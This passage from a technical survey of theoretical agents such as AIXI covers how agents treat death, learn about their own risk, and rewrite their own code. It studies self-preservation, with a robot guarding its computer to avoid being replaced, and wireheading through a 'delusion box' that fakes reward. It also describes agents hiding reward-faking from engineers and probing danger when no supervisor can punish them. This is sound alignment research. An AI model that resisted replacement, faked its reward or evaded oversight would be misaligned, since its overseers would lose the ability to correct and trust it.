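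Now subtract a constant $c$ from both rewards. The safe policy always collects its reward, so its value drops by the full $c$, to $1-c$. The risky policy is usually dead before most of the rewards arrive, so it loses only a third as much, and its value becomes $(2-c)/3$. The risky policy is better when

$$\frac{2-c}{3}>1-c,\qquad\text{that is, when } c>\frac12.$$

| Subtracted from each reward | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
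|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

The ranking reverses while both rewards are still positive. At $c=0.6$, death is the worst possible outcome for the agent, yet it does better by taking a 50% risk of death at every step. Theorem 7 does not rule this out, because action 2 is never certain to be fatal. Since the agent faces the same choice at every step and discounting is geometric, the better of these two policies is also the best of all policies. An agent that knows this environment would therefore switch from always choosing the safe action to always choosing the risky one as $c$ rises above 1/2.

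The matching environment with a death state shows what causes the reversal. Under the risky policy, the steps when the agent is dead carry two thirds of the total discount weight. If the designer subtracts $c$ from the death reward as well, the risky policy's value falls by another $2c/3$, to $2/3-c$. This is 1/3 below the safe policy's value of $1-c$ for every $c$.

### Ignorance instead of death

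In the perilous environment, missing probability means death because Wyeth and Hutter define it that way. In AIXI's mixture, missing probability comes from programs that stop printing output, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these programs tend to stop where the agent would die. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the work, Wyeth says more bluntly that nobody has sufficiently justified interpreting missing probability as death.

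The missing probability could differ from the agent's actual chance of dying. For example, a program that predicts a robot's camera images might model the weather badly and get stuck in an endless loop on the first cloudy day. Some probability then goes missing, even though the robot is in no danger. Another program might correctly predict that a fall will smash the robot, then keep printing black images whatever the robot does, so no probability goes missing when the robot is destroyed.

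Wyeth and Hutter describe two interpretations of the mixture. In the death interpretation, each program is a hypothesis about how the world works, and if its output stops, the world ends as far as the agent is concerned. They prove that a semimeasure interpreted this way corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which each finite history gets the probability that goes missing at its end. In the other interpretation, the programs are only tools for prediction. If a program's output stops, it makes no further predictions, and the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next.

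A result about Solomonoff's predictor $M$ gives some support to the ignorance reading. Lattimore and colleagues consider infinite sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it, while the other bits can be anything, including patterns that no computer could produce. The normalised version of $M$ learns to predict the copied bits on every such sequence, but $M$ itself fails on some of them. On those sequences, its probability for the wrong bit still shrinks to zero, so the probability it fails to give to the right bit must be missing probability. If missing probability were the chance of death, $M$ would keep assigning probability to a death that never comes, however long the sequence continues. But the result covers only infinite sequences, so it doesn't rule out that missing probability sometimes reflects a real chance of ending.

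### Credal sets and the Choquet integral

An agent that interprets the missing probability as ignorance still needs a way to compare actions. Wyeth and Hutter take one from imprecise probability theory, which covers cases where the evidence does not determine a single probability distribution. The theory uses a credal set, which contains every distribution compatible with what is known.

Suppose an agent is about to receive one last reward, which must be either 10 or 4. Its predictor gives a probability of 0.5 to the 10 and 0.3 to the 4, and 0.2 is missing. The credal set contains every distribution that gives at least 0.5 to the 10 and at least 0.3 to the 4. The missing 0.2 can go to either reward or be split between them. The expected reward is lowest if all of it goes to the 4:

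$$0.5\times10+0.5\times4=7.$$

The Choquet integral gets to the same number without a search through the credal set. For a non-negative quantity $f$, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db,$$

where $\nu(f\ge b)$ is the probability that the predictor has definitely assigned to getting at least $b$. The reward is certain to be at least 4, which contributes 4. There is a definite probability of 0.5 that it will be 6 higher than that, which contributes another 3. For the semimeasures in question, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected value in the credal set. An agent that maximises it therefore picks the policy whose worst case is best.

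If the missing 0.2 is the probability of death, it adds nothing to the expected reward, which in this example is $5+1.2=6.2$. Normalisation instead divides the 0.2 between the other two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, which raises the expected reward to $6.2/0.8=7.75$.

Wyeth and Hutter then prove that AIXI's standard value function, in its recursive form, is already a Choquet integral, provided that there are finitely many possible rewards, none of them negative and one of them zero. If a reward of zero were possible in the example, the worst case would assign it the missing probability of 0.2, and the expected reward would be 6.2, the same as on the death reading. In general, when a history breaks off, the worst continuation gives zero reward at every later step, which leaves the agent with the same total as if it had died. Such an agent would therefore make the same choices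 whether it expected to die or assumed the worst about a future it couldn't predict.

The perilous environment does not meet the condition, because its only rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation of a broken-off history now gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the steps after the break have two thirds of the total weight. The risky policy is therefore worth $2/3+2/3=4/3$, more than the safe policy's 1. This makes sense if the missing probability represents the agent's ignorance of what will happen next, because even the worst outcome gives it the same reward per step as playing safe.

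The same environment thus leads to different behaviour depending on what the agent makes of the gap:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always choosing action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only histories that never end count (the older formula) | 0 | Safe |
| Death, with zero reward from then on | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible rewards from then on | 4/3 | Risky |
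| Solomonoff normalisation, which removes the gap | 2 | Risky |

Under the worst-case treatment, subtracting a constant $c$ from every possible reward no longer changes the ranking, because the worst reward also falls by $c$ and both policies lose exactly $c$. But the agent's behaviour now depends on which rewards its designer lists as possible. If the designer adds a reward of zero to the list, the risky policy's value falls from 4/3 back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy, even though the environment assigns no definite probability to a reward of zero.

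### What the integral cannot express

Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function, which gives a number to each whole history. On the death reading, the designer has to give utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones, and is free to make a history that ends worth more than any of its possible continuations, or less than all of them. With the Choquet integral, the designer has no such freedom, because a history that breaks off is always worth as much as its worst infinite continuation.

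The integral therefore cannot represent an agent that prefers death to the worst possible continuation, such as the death-seeking agent of Theorem 8. If all rewards are negative, death preserves the agent's total so far, while every continuation lowers it. With rewards from −1 to 0, a history that ends is worth as much as its best possible continuation, so interpreting the missing probability as death is equivalent to being optimistic about it. A worst-case agent facing the same rewards would not seek out actions that lead to full semimeasure loss, because it would value them as if they gave a reward of −1 at every step, which is the lowest value any action can have.

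The choice of utility function is also limited under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter require the function to be continuous, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount future rewards is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and gets $1-1/t$ for pressing it at step $t$. It has to press the button eventually to get any reward, but it would always get more by waiting one more step.

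### What a computer can approximate

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but some versions are further from being computable than others. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent is useless as a guide to practice unless it is limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of answers that approach the true value, even though it may be impossible to tell how close any of them is.

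AIXI is not limit computable, partly because of ties. To choose exactly the best action, it would have to recognise when two actions have precisely the same value, which is harder than determining which of two unequal values is larger. Leike and Hutter therefore consider agents whose value is within a small margin of the best. With the older value formula, even these agents are not limit computable for some choices of universal computer. With the recursive formula, they always are, provided rewards are never negative, because looking further ahead then never lowers the estimated total. The older formula can fail because computing it requires determining which histories go on forever. Removing all the silent programs from Solomonoff's mixture leads to the same difficulty, and the resulting predictor is not limit computable either.

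Wyeth and Hutter show that if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and approximable from below, their worst-case value function is also approximable from below, meaning that a program can produce estimates that rise towards the value and never fall. The estimates change because a program that seems to have stopped printing may only be slow. When it prints its next symbol, some probability moves from a history that seemed to end there to one of its continuations. If an ended history counts as the worst case, this move can never lower the estimated value. If ending is better than some of the continuations, as it is on the death reading with negative rewards, the estimate may have to fall, so approximation from below fails in general.

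The practical gain is modest, because agents that come within a small margin of AIXI's best value need only limit computability, which Leike and Hutter had already established. The stronger property is more useful for proving that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, gets closer to AIXI as those limits rise. Wyeth and Hutter also accept that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether there is a philosophically sound way to normalise the missing probability instead.

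## What a surviving agent learns about its own risk of death

An agent learns by comparing what it expected to perceive with what it then perceives. A robot that safely crosses a weak bridge learns something about the bridge, but if the bridge collapses and destroys the robot, no percept follows and the robot learns nothing. An agent's only direct evidence about its own risk of death therefore comes from occasions when it survived.

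The usual way of scoring predictors has the same gap. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, writes out a score for Solomonoff's prediction problem. The score adds up how well a predictor did on each symbol, up to the last one the environment prints, so a predictor that never allows for an ending isn't penalized when one comes.

### Three theorems about survival

Martin and colleagues worked out how this affects AIXI, treating missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. They call an environment safe if no probability is ever missing, whatever the agent does, and risky otherwise. Solomonoff normalisation turns a risky environment $\mu$ into a safe one, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, by dividing the missing probability among the possible percepts. The percepts keep their relative probabilities, but the agent never dies in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$.

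Theorem 9 assumes that the true environment is computable and safe. AIXI's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, whatever actions it takes. Because the true probabilities add up to 1, the sum of AIXI's probabilities approaches 1, and its estimated chance of death goes to zero, which is the correct value in a safe environment.

In Theorem 10, the true environment is risky, and the agent's hypotheses include both it and its safe twin. Suppose $\mu$ gives the two possible percepts probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, so that 0.2 is missing. The twin gives them 0.625 and 0.375. Whichever percept arrives, $\mu$ gave it 80% of the probability that the twin did, so the agent's belief in $\mu$ relative to the twin falls to 80% of what it was. In general, if $w$ is the weight the agent gives to a hypothesis and $L_\mu$ is the true chance of death at that step,

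$$\frac{w_{\mu}(h_{<t+1})}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h_{<t+1})}=\big(1-L_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)\big)\,\frac{w_{\mu}(h_{<t})}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h_{<t})}.$$

The ratio falls whenever the agent survives a risk. It never rises, because only the agent's death would favour $\mu$ over the twin, and the agent cannot observe its own death.

Theorem 11 concerns AIXI in a risky environment that is computable. AIXI's estimated chance of death again goes to zero, although the true chance may not. The proof limits the total error between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin:

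$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\mu_{\text{norm}}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)-\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big)^2\Big]\le \ln 2\cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}}).$$

Here $K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the twin. Infinitely many non-negative terms can have a finite total only if they shrink to zero, so AIXI ends up predicting what the safe twin would produce. The proof relies on AIXI giving more weight to shorter programs, so Theorem 11, unlike Theorems 9 and 10, does not automatically apply to agents that weight their hypotheses differently.

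All three results depend on interpreting missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter offer an alternative interpretation of it as ignorance, under which Theorem 11 would mean only that AIXI becomes less ignorant of its next percept as its history grows.

### Twenty crossings of a bridge

An agent that runs a 10% risk of death at every step will almost certainly die long before it gets near the limit in Theorem 11. Its beliefs about that risk while it is alive depend on how fast its estimate falls.

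Suppose a robot crosses a bridge once per step. It initially gives equal weight to two hypotheses: the bridge is sound, or it has a 10% chance of collapsing under the robot at each crossing. After $n$ successful crossings, the risky hypothesis has weight $0.9^n/(1+0.9^n)$. The robot's estimated risk for the next crossing is a tenth of that.

| Crossings survived | Chance of surviving that many on a risky bridge | Weight of the risky hypothesis | Estimated risk of the next crossing |
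|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

After surviving 20 crossings, the robot estimates the risk of death at about 1%, but if the true risk is 10%, the next crossing is as dangerous as the first. The lower estimate also means that the robot will cross for a smaller reward. If living on has a value of 10, death has a value of zero and the discount factor is 0.9, the robot will accept the next crossing for an extra reward of about 0.1, when a true risk of 10% would require 0.9.

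Survival has the same effect on an agent that wants to die. If all its rewards are negative and it keeps crossing in the hope that the bridge will collapse, each crossing it survives makes it less confident that the bridge can kill it.

### Whether the survivor is mistaken

Martin and colleagues describe AIXI's growing confidence as an observation selection effect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for cases where evidence is filtered by the need for someone to be there to observe it. In a standard illustration, someone who catches only long fish in a net with six-inch holes learns little about how many short fish are in the pond.

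*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies the idea to human extinction. It concludes that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that kill all observers, because nobody would be left to find evidence of one. If this is right, the robot should distrust its 20 crossings as evidence of safety for the same reason.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is evidence of safety. He writes that people's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. Suppose the fisher knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is then good evidence that the pond has no short fish, even though the net could not have caught any.

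Thomas's main argument compares two people. Jack lives on Earth, where a supervolcano could have ended all life before he was born. Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her, and knows Earth's history. Jill could have found that life on Earth had ended, so its survival clearly gives her evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history, and the only relevant thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. That fact is no more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so Thomas concludes that they should agree about the risk.

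For the robot, the counterpart of Jill is an engineer on the riverbank who starts with the same beliefs and chose this robot to watch before its first crossing. After watching it survive 20 crossings, she also gives the risky hypothesis a weight of 11%. Before the first crossing, she expects the robot to survive with probability 95%, which would lower the weight from 50% to 47.4%. With probability 5%, the bridge collapses and the weight rises to 100%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50%, so her belief does not move towards safety on average. The robot's belief in the risky hypothesis can only fall, because the collapse that would raise it also destroys the robot.

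Now suppose that 1,000 robots are on sound bridges and another 1,000 are on risky ones. After 20 crossings, all the robots on sound bridges and about 122 of those on risky ones are still running. About 11% of the survivors are on risky bridges, which matches the weight each survivor gives to being on one. The survivors have reasoned correctly, but the 122 on risky bridges underestimate their danger by a factor of nine. If every bridge had been risky, every survivor would be too confident because of its starting weights, and none could discover the error by crossing again.

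How the engineer chose the robot also matters. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would probably have found ten such people anyway. Likewise, an engineer who searches a large fleet for any robot with 20 crossings will find one whether or not the bridge is sound. A new robot that inherits the chosen robot's memories should not treat those crossings as its own.

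Thomas also examines the calculation behind the anthropic shadow. Suppose the chance of an eruption is 1/2 in each period and life survives one eruption in ten. Among the periods that life survives, the share with an eruption is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5+0.5\times0.1}=\frac{1}{11},$$

so survivors in such a world would typically find a record that understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but points out that long survival in such a world is very unlikely. The chance of lasting 20 periods is about six in a million, compared with 18% if the true rate is 1/11. When both facts are taken into account, the recorded frequency is a fair estimate of the true one.

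That conclusion assumes that the survivors already know what share of eruptions is fatal. An agent like AIXI has to learn this, and every accident it survives makes accidents look less deadly. Thomas also expects disagreement over how people should reason before they know which person they are. Some theories let the number of observers in each possible world affect the probabilities, but Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about a coin toss should not depend on how many people the toss brings into existence.

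### Beliefs about actions the agent has never taken

Theorem 11 covers only the actions the agent actually takes, which Martin and colleagues illustrate with an agent beside a cliff. Walking along the top is perfectly safe, jumping is certain death, and AIXI never jumps. Suppose it starts with equal weight on the hypotheses that jumping kills and that jumping is harmless. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts for walking, so the weights are still equal after a million steps. AIXI's estimated risk of death from walking goes to zero, but its estimated risk from jumping stays at 50%.

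A false fear would last just as long, because if AIXI gives enough weight to the idea that a harmless door is deadly, it will never open the door and find out. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves more generally that AIXI explores too little to get rid of the bias in its initial weights, so the bias can last indefinitely. An agent that takes the risk and survives becomes less cautious.

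An agent can also learn from what happens to others. Suppose the robot has never crossed the bridge and assigns an 80% probability to the bridge being sound, 10% to it being weak and dangerous to all robots, and 10% to it being weak and dangerous only to other robots. As before, a weak bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing under a robot it is dangerous to, so the robot estimates its own risk at 1%. It then sees another robot fall through. This rules out a sound bridge and leaves the other two hypotheses equally probable, so the estimate rises to 5%. Theorem 10 still holds, because the accident was equally likely under both remaining hypotheses. How much the robot learns about its own risk depends on how strongly it already believed that a bridge dangerous to other robots would also be dangerous to it.

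### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI doubt that it could believe this. Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces this criticism to a 2008 blog comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its head to see what happens, because it cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computation.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, develops the charge as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI. He suggests that AIXI would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil fell. If grit had often blocked its camera, it might even expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

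The defender proposes training AIXI by having a supervisor reduce its reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger replies that AIXI would then learn to predict what its supervisors consider dangerous, and they may overlook an unfamiliar threat. Small punishments would not deter AIXI if it predicted that there might be a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. The expected punishment might have to be as large as all the reward it could still earn. AIXI would also observe the supervisor's hands moving towards the punishment button, and might try the cliff when nobody was there to press it.

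The defender then proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can at least represent its percepts ending. Bensinger answers that a halting instruction takes extra bits. Nothing in AIXI's past could favour a program with that instruction over a shorter one that predicts the same past and then continues. Ten extra bits would cut a program's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because AIXI's mixture already contains programs that stop printing, and AIXI does not need such programs in order to avoid dropping the anvil. Under Theorem 5, a program in which the camera goes black and the reward stays at zero makes dropping the anvil just as unattractive as a program that stops printing. Bensinger doubts that AIXI would give much weight to a program that predicts endless zeros, because every run of zeros in its experience has ended. But a short program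 that models the laboratory's physics would also model the camera breaking, and might need extra code to keep the picture going afterwards. Simplicity could therefore favour either prediction, and which one it favours may depend on the universal computer used to define program length.

AIXI also experiments only when it expects the result to be worth the reward it gives up. If it starts out expecting strongly enough that anvils will harm it, it will keep avoiding them, as it does the cliff. The critics have shown that nothing in AIXI's design guarantees that it will protect itself, but not that it will destroy itself. Any agent that learns by trial and error lacks that guarantee, because its first mistake can be fatal.

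Bensinger's better argument is that AIXI cannot learn about its own risk from what happens to others. He can watch other people suffer brain damage and conclude that the same could happen to him, because he thinks of himself as one mind among many. AIXI can predict how damage affects a human brain, but it cannot apply the lesson to itself because none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. Soares finds a similar problem in computable versions of AIXI. A predictor that considers only worlds needing at most a fixed number of computing steps per turn, but takes more steps than that itself, gives zero probability to any world that contains it.

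Soares also describes a game in which an agent can lose prizes by computing too much. The agent can take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent's computer. The outcome depends on how the agent computes its action as well as on which action it sends, but the environments in Hutter's model receive only the action.

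One proposed repair, which Fox's entry mentions, changes how AIXI handles past actions that it would not have chosen. Suppose engineers briefly interfere with its hardware, so that it selects "left" and its arm moves right. The usual version takes its past actions as given and draws no conclusion from the fact that it would have chosen differently. The repaired version ignores the record of its actions, works out again what it would have chosen at each step, and compares those choices with what it saw its arm do. It learns from the mismatches that some physical events change its actions, and it could then infer that a falling anvil would change them permanently.

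The repaired agent still has no hypothesis in which its choices are physical events. It also needs engineers to tamper with it harmlessly before it meets anything that could destroy it. A real machine could only approximate AIXI, and as its approximation improved, it might mistake its own earlier errors for tampering. It could then seek more computing power to protect itself.

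## Death as a change to the agent's code

The repaired version of AIXI can only infer tampering from odd movements of its arm. Two 2011 papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring put the agent's program in the environment from the start. In one paper the environment can read the program, and in the other it can also rewrite it. An agent dies in this setting when the environment replaces its program with one that no longer pursues the original aim. The death can be reversed, because the environment can restore the old program.

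### A program that the environment can read

*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) splits the agent into its code, stored as text in the world, and an outside machine that runs whatever code it finds there. The machine finishes even infinite computations instantly, so nobody could build it, but it allows the agents to be as capable as AIXI.

At each step, the code outputs an ordinary action $a$ and the code $c$ that will run next. Usually $c$ is the same text as before. To choose well, the agent has to predict what its successor would do, and it judges the results by its present utility function $u$:

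$$v_t(h,\langle a,c\rangle)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\big],\qquad h'=hao.$$

Here $\rho$ gives the agent's probability for each observation $o$, $w$ is the weight on a future step, and $c(h')$ is the choice that the new code would make. As long as the environment cannot read the agent's code, the agent does not need to change it. If another program would do better, the agent can simulate that program and take the same actions.

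An environment that can read the agent's code can reward the agent for changing it. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the "Simpleton Gambit", in which a trusted scientist offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but as intelligent as a stone. In the formal version, the environment offers a reward-seeking agent a reward of 1 at every future step if the agent rewrites itself into a program that always takes action 0.

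Suppose the agent looks $m$ steps ahead, gives probability $p$ to the offer being genuine, and would earn an average reward of $\bar r$ by refusing a genuine offer. Accepting is worth at least $mp$. Refusing is worth at most $m(1-p)+m\bar r p$, even if the agent would get the full reward whenever the offer is false. So the agent accepts once

$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the agent's normal reward is 0.5, it accepts when it is more than 67% sure. At a normal reward of 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure.

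The gambit also makes a standard test of optimality unreliable. The test compares a learning agent with a fully informed agent that has the same history. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton on the first step, the informed agent must do the same to share its history. Both then always choose the same actions, so the simpleton gets a perfect score. Orseau and Ring looked for a better test but found none without problems.

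### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) lets the agent control its own inputs through a device called the delusion box. With each action, the agent sends the box a small program $d_t$. The box applies this program to the world's output $o^e_t$, so the agent observes $o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut by which an agent could alter its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

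A reward-seeking agent will set the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It will do this by the time the probability it assigns to the box's existence exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, the same threshold as in the gambit.

An agent with a goal can have reason to use the box even when the box is much less likely to exist. Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations and whose utility halves with each step of delay. If achieving the goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, faking them is worth 1/8 and achieving the goal is worth 1/1,024. A 1/128 probability that the box exists is therefore enough to make trying to use it as valuable as pursuing the goal. An agent that seeks correct predictions also uses the box to feed itself a sequence it can predict.

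### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau next let the environment overwrite the agent's code, which nothing outside the agent could damage in the setup so far. The agent proposes its next code, but the environment returns the code $c_t$ that actually runs, which may differ from the proposal.

The survival agent defined for this setting aims only to keep its original code, $c_0$. Its utility is 1 at every step when $c_t=c_0$ and 0 at every other step.

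They present their results as numbered "statements" with "arguments", and say that most of these fall short of theorems and proofs. Statement 5 is that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. The argument uses an environment with two actions, where action 1 leaves the agent's code alone and action 0 deletes the code for one step and then restores it. The agent loses a unit of utility each time it tries action 0, and gets full utility each time it takes action 1. Once it is confident enough that it lives in this environment, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or starts to reveal useful information about a coming danger, the agent will not find out.

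The step from "sufficiently confident" to "never again" uses a technique from Orseau's earlier proof about AIXI. Ring and Orseau say that the technique also works here but do not write out the proof, so their argument for Statement 5 is a sketch. It is plausible, because action 1 already gives the highest possible utility, and trying action 0 could only help if the agent took seriously the possibility that action 1 would later give less.

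### When staying intact is all that is left

Statement 6 is the best-known result of the paper. It compares the survival agent with a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box, under these conditions:

- At any step, the code that runs is either the original or a "simpleton" program, which always takes action 0, proposes itself as the next code and makes the box output 0.
- The true reward also reaches the agent by another channel, so that it can fake its reward without blinding itself.
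- Both agents already know the environment and act optimally in it.

Ring and Orseau argue that the two agents are equivalent under these conditions. Both give the same weights to future steps, so they are equivalent if they receive the same utility at each step. While the original code is running, it sets the box to report a reward of 1, because that is the highest reward and using the box carries no penalty. When the simpleton is running instead, the reward is 0. These rewards match the survival agent's utility, which is 1 when the original code is running and 0 otherwise.

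This argument is effectively a proof, except for a mismatch of one step. The survival agent's utility depends on the code that the environment returns at the end of a step, whereas the reward depends on the code that was running at the start, so the reward-seeking agent behaves like a survival agent that looks ahead one fewer step.

For example, engineers might sometimes permanently replace a warehouse robot's code with the simpleton, with a probability that depends on what the robot is doing. The robot can deliver parcels, wait in a locked storeroom or guard its own computer. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of $x$ per step and a probability $p$ of replacement after each step, an activity is worth $x/(1-0.9(1-p))$.

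| Activity | True reward per step | Chance of replacement per step | Value with the true reward | Value with the reward fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering parcels | 0.8 | 5% | 5.52 | 6.90 |
| Waiting in the storeroom | 0.2 | 1% | 1.83 | 9.17 |
| Guarding its computer | 0 | 0% | 0 | 10 |

Without the box, the robot delivers parcels. With it, the robot guards its computer, although nobody rewarded it for that. The last column no longer depends on the true rewards. It is the expected discounted number of steps with the original code running, so raising the true reward for deliveries to 0.99 would change nothing. The one-step mismatch doesn't matter here either. With the survival agent's own utility, the three values are 6.55, 9.08 and 10, in the same order.

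### Other replacement programs and weaker boxes

Much of this depends on the simpleton being the only possible replacement. If the replacement were a program that only kept the box's output at 1, the robot's reward would stay at 1 whether or not the engineers replaced its code. Every activity would then be worth 10, and the robot would have no reason to guard anything. In the Simpleton Gambit, which is a case of this kind, a reward-seeking agent gives up its code for a guaranteed reward, but a survival agent refuses because it gets no utility after the change. The reward-seeking agent protects its code only if the replacement would earn less reward.

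The robot's incentive to prevent its replacement depends on how much value it would lose by being replaced. Suppose the engineers install a corrected program that turns the box off and safely delivers parcels for a reward of 0.8 at every step. Being replaced now leaves the robot with a value of 8 instead of 0. The three activities are worth 9.38, 9.83 and 10. Guarding the computer is still the best choice, but its advantage over delivering parcels falls from 3.10 to 0.62.

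The box must also be able to fake a reward above about 0.55 for the robot to prefer guarding the computer. If it could raise the reward only to 0.5, guarding would be worth 5, and the robot would go back to delivering parcels for 5.52. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent's instructions to the box are hidden from the rest of the environment. If the engineers could see the robot faking its reward and were more likely to rewrite it as a result, using the box would itself be risky.

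Without the extra channel for true information, an agent that fakes its inputs cannot see threats coming. Ring and Orseau discuss this problem for goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which have to replace what they observe. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box, or it might pursue the goal without using the box. A prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to live longer, but each look exposes it to prediction errors. These are informed guesses, not derivations.

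Extending Statement 6 to agents that are still learning is also a guess. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect that such agents will come to behave like the optimal ones. But their broader conclusion, that real reward-seeking agents can behave exactly like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", also requires a shortcut that yields more reward than doing the intended task and a replacement that would lose the shortcut. The second condition seems easy to meet, since engineers who discover that a robot is faking its reward will probably want to stop it.

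The setup also leaves the agent's memory untouched. In a 2012 follow-up, Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the memory too and showed that in certain environments an agent can be optimal only if its behavior is truly random.

Bill Hibbard accepted the argument about the box but thought that a different utility function would avoid the problem. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the reward-seeking agent to the rats in a 1954 experiment, which pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains. An agent whose utility depends on its model of the world, rather than directly on its observations, has less reason to use the box because it can predict that the box would change what it sees without changing the things it values. The robot would then count delivered parcels, and the last column of the table would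 no longer apply.

Such an agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways, such as by shooting itself with a pistol it mistakes for a hair dryer.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

One agent in Ring and Orseau's comparison, the knowledge-seeking agent, has no reason to use the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and observations that it has programmed itself rule out no hypotheses about the world behind the box. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total initial weight of the hypotheses that still fit the history. If four hypotheses start with a weight of 0.25 each and an observation eliminates two of them, the utility rises from −1 to −0.5.

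This agent has some reason to survive, since a simpleton cannot choose informative experiments, but according to Statement 7 it cannot be reduced to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simpler related agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its next input differs from its prediction. They assume that after a modification the input is always 0, which is easy to predict, so only an intact agent can get utility. But an intact agent sometimes predicts correctly and gets none, so its utility differs from the survival agent's.

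That is an informal argument by analogy, and it doesn't show that the agents behave differently, because agents with different utility functions can still behave alike. The warehouse example shows a difference for the surprise-seeking agent. Suppose something surprises it on half of its steps while it delivers parcels, on a tenth of them in the storeroom and never while it guards its computer. Delivering parcels is then worth 3.45, staying in the storeroom 0.92 and guarding the computer 0. The agent therefore delivers parcels despite the 5% risk, whereas a survival agent would guard its computer.

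Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but later results make this harder to accept. Their agent looks for unpredictable input, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that noise distracts such an agent in environments with real randomness. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, placed two such agents in a grid world with a tile that produced random percepts. Both stopped exploring and watched the tile. An agent that sought changes in its own beliefs ignored the noise and explored normally.

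The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't value its own mind very highly either. In the companion paper, it accepts the Simpleton Gambit when only simpletons will receive complex new observations, because its utility depends on how many hypotheses the history rules out, even if nothing is left that could understand them.

### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent that can rewrite itself will do so to its own detriment. In their model, each action also selects the agent's next policy or utility function. They assume that the modification itself affects neither the percepts nor the utility of a history.

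Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets its utility from rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to a constant 1. Whether it sends the command depends on how it calculates value:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function that it will have by then. The command gives it the highest possible value, 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, so it sends it (Theorem 14).
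- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on acting, whatever it does to itself. It expects the same future either way, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident (Theorem 15).
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts what its modified successor would do. A successor that is satisfied with any position would play bad chess, so it doesn't send the command.

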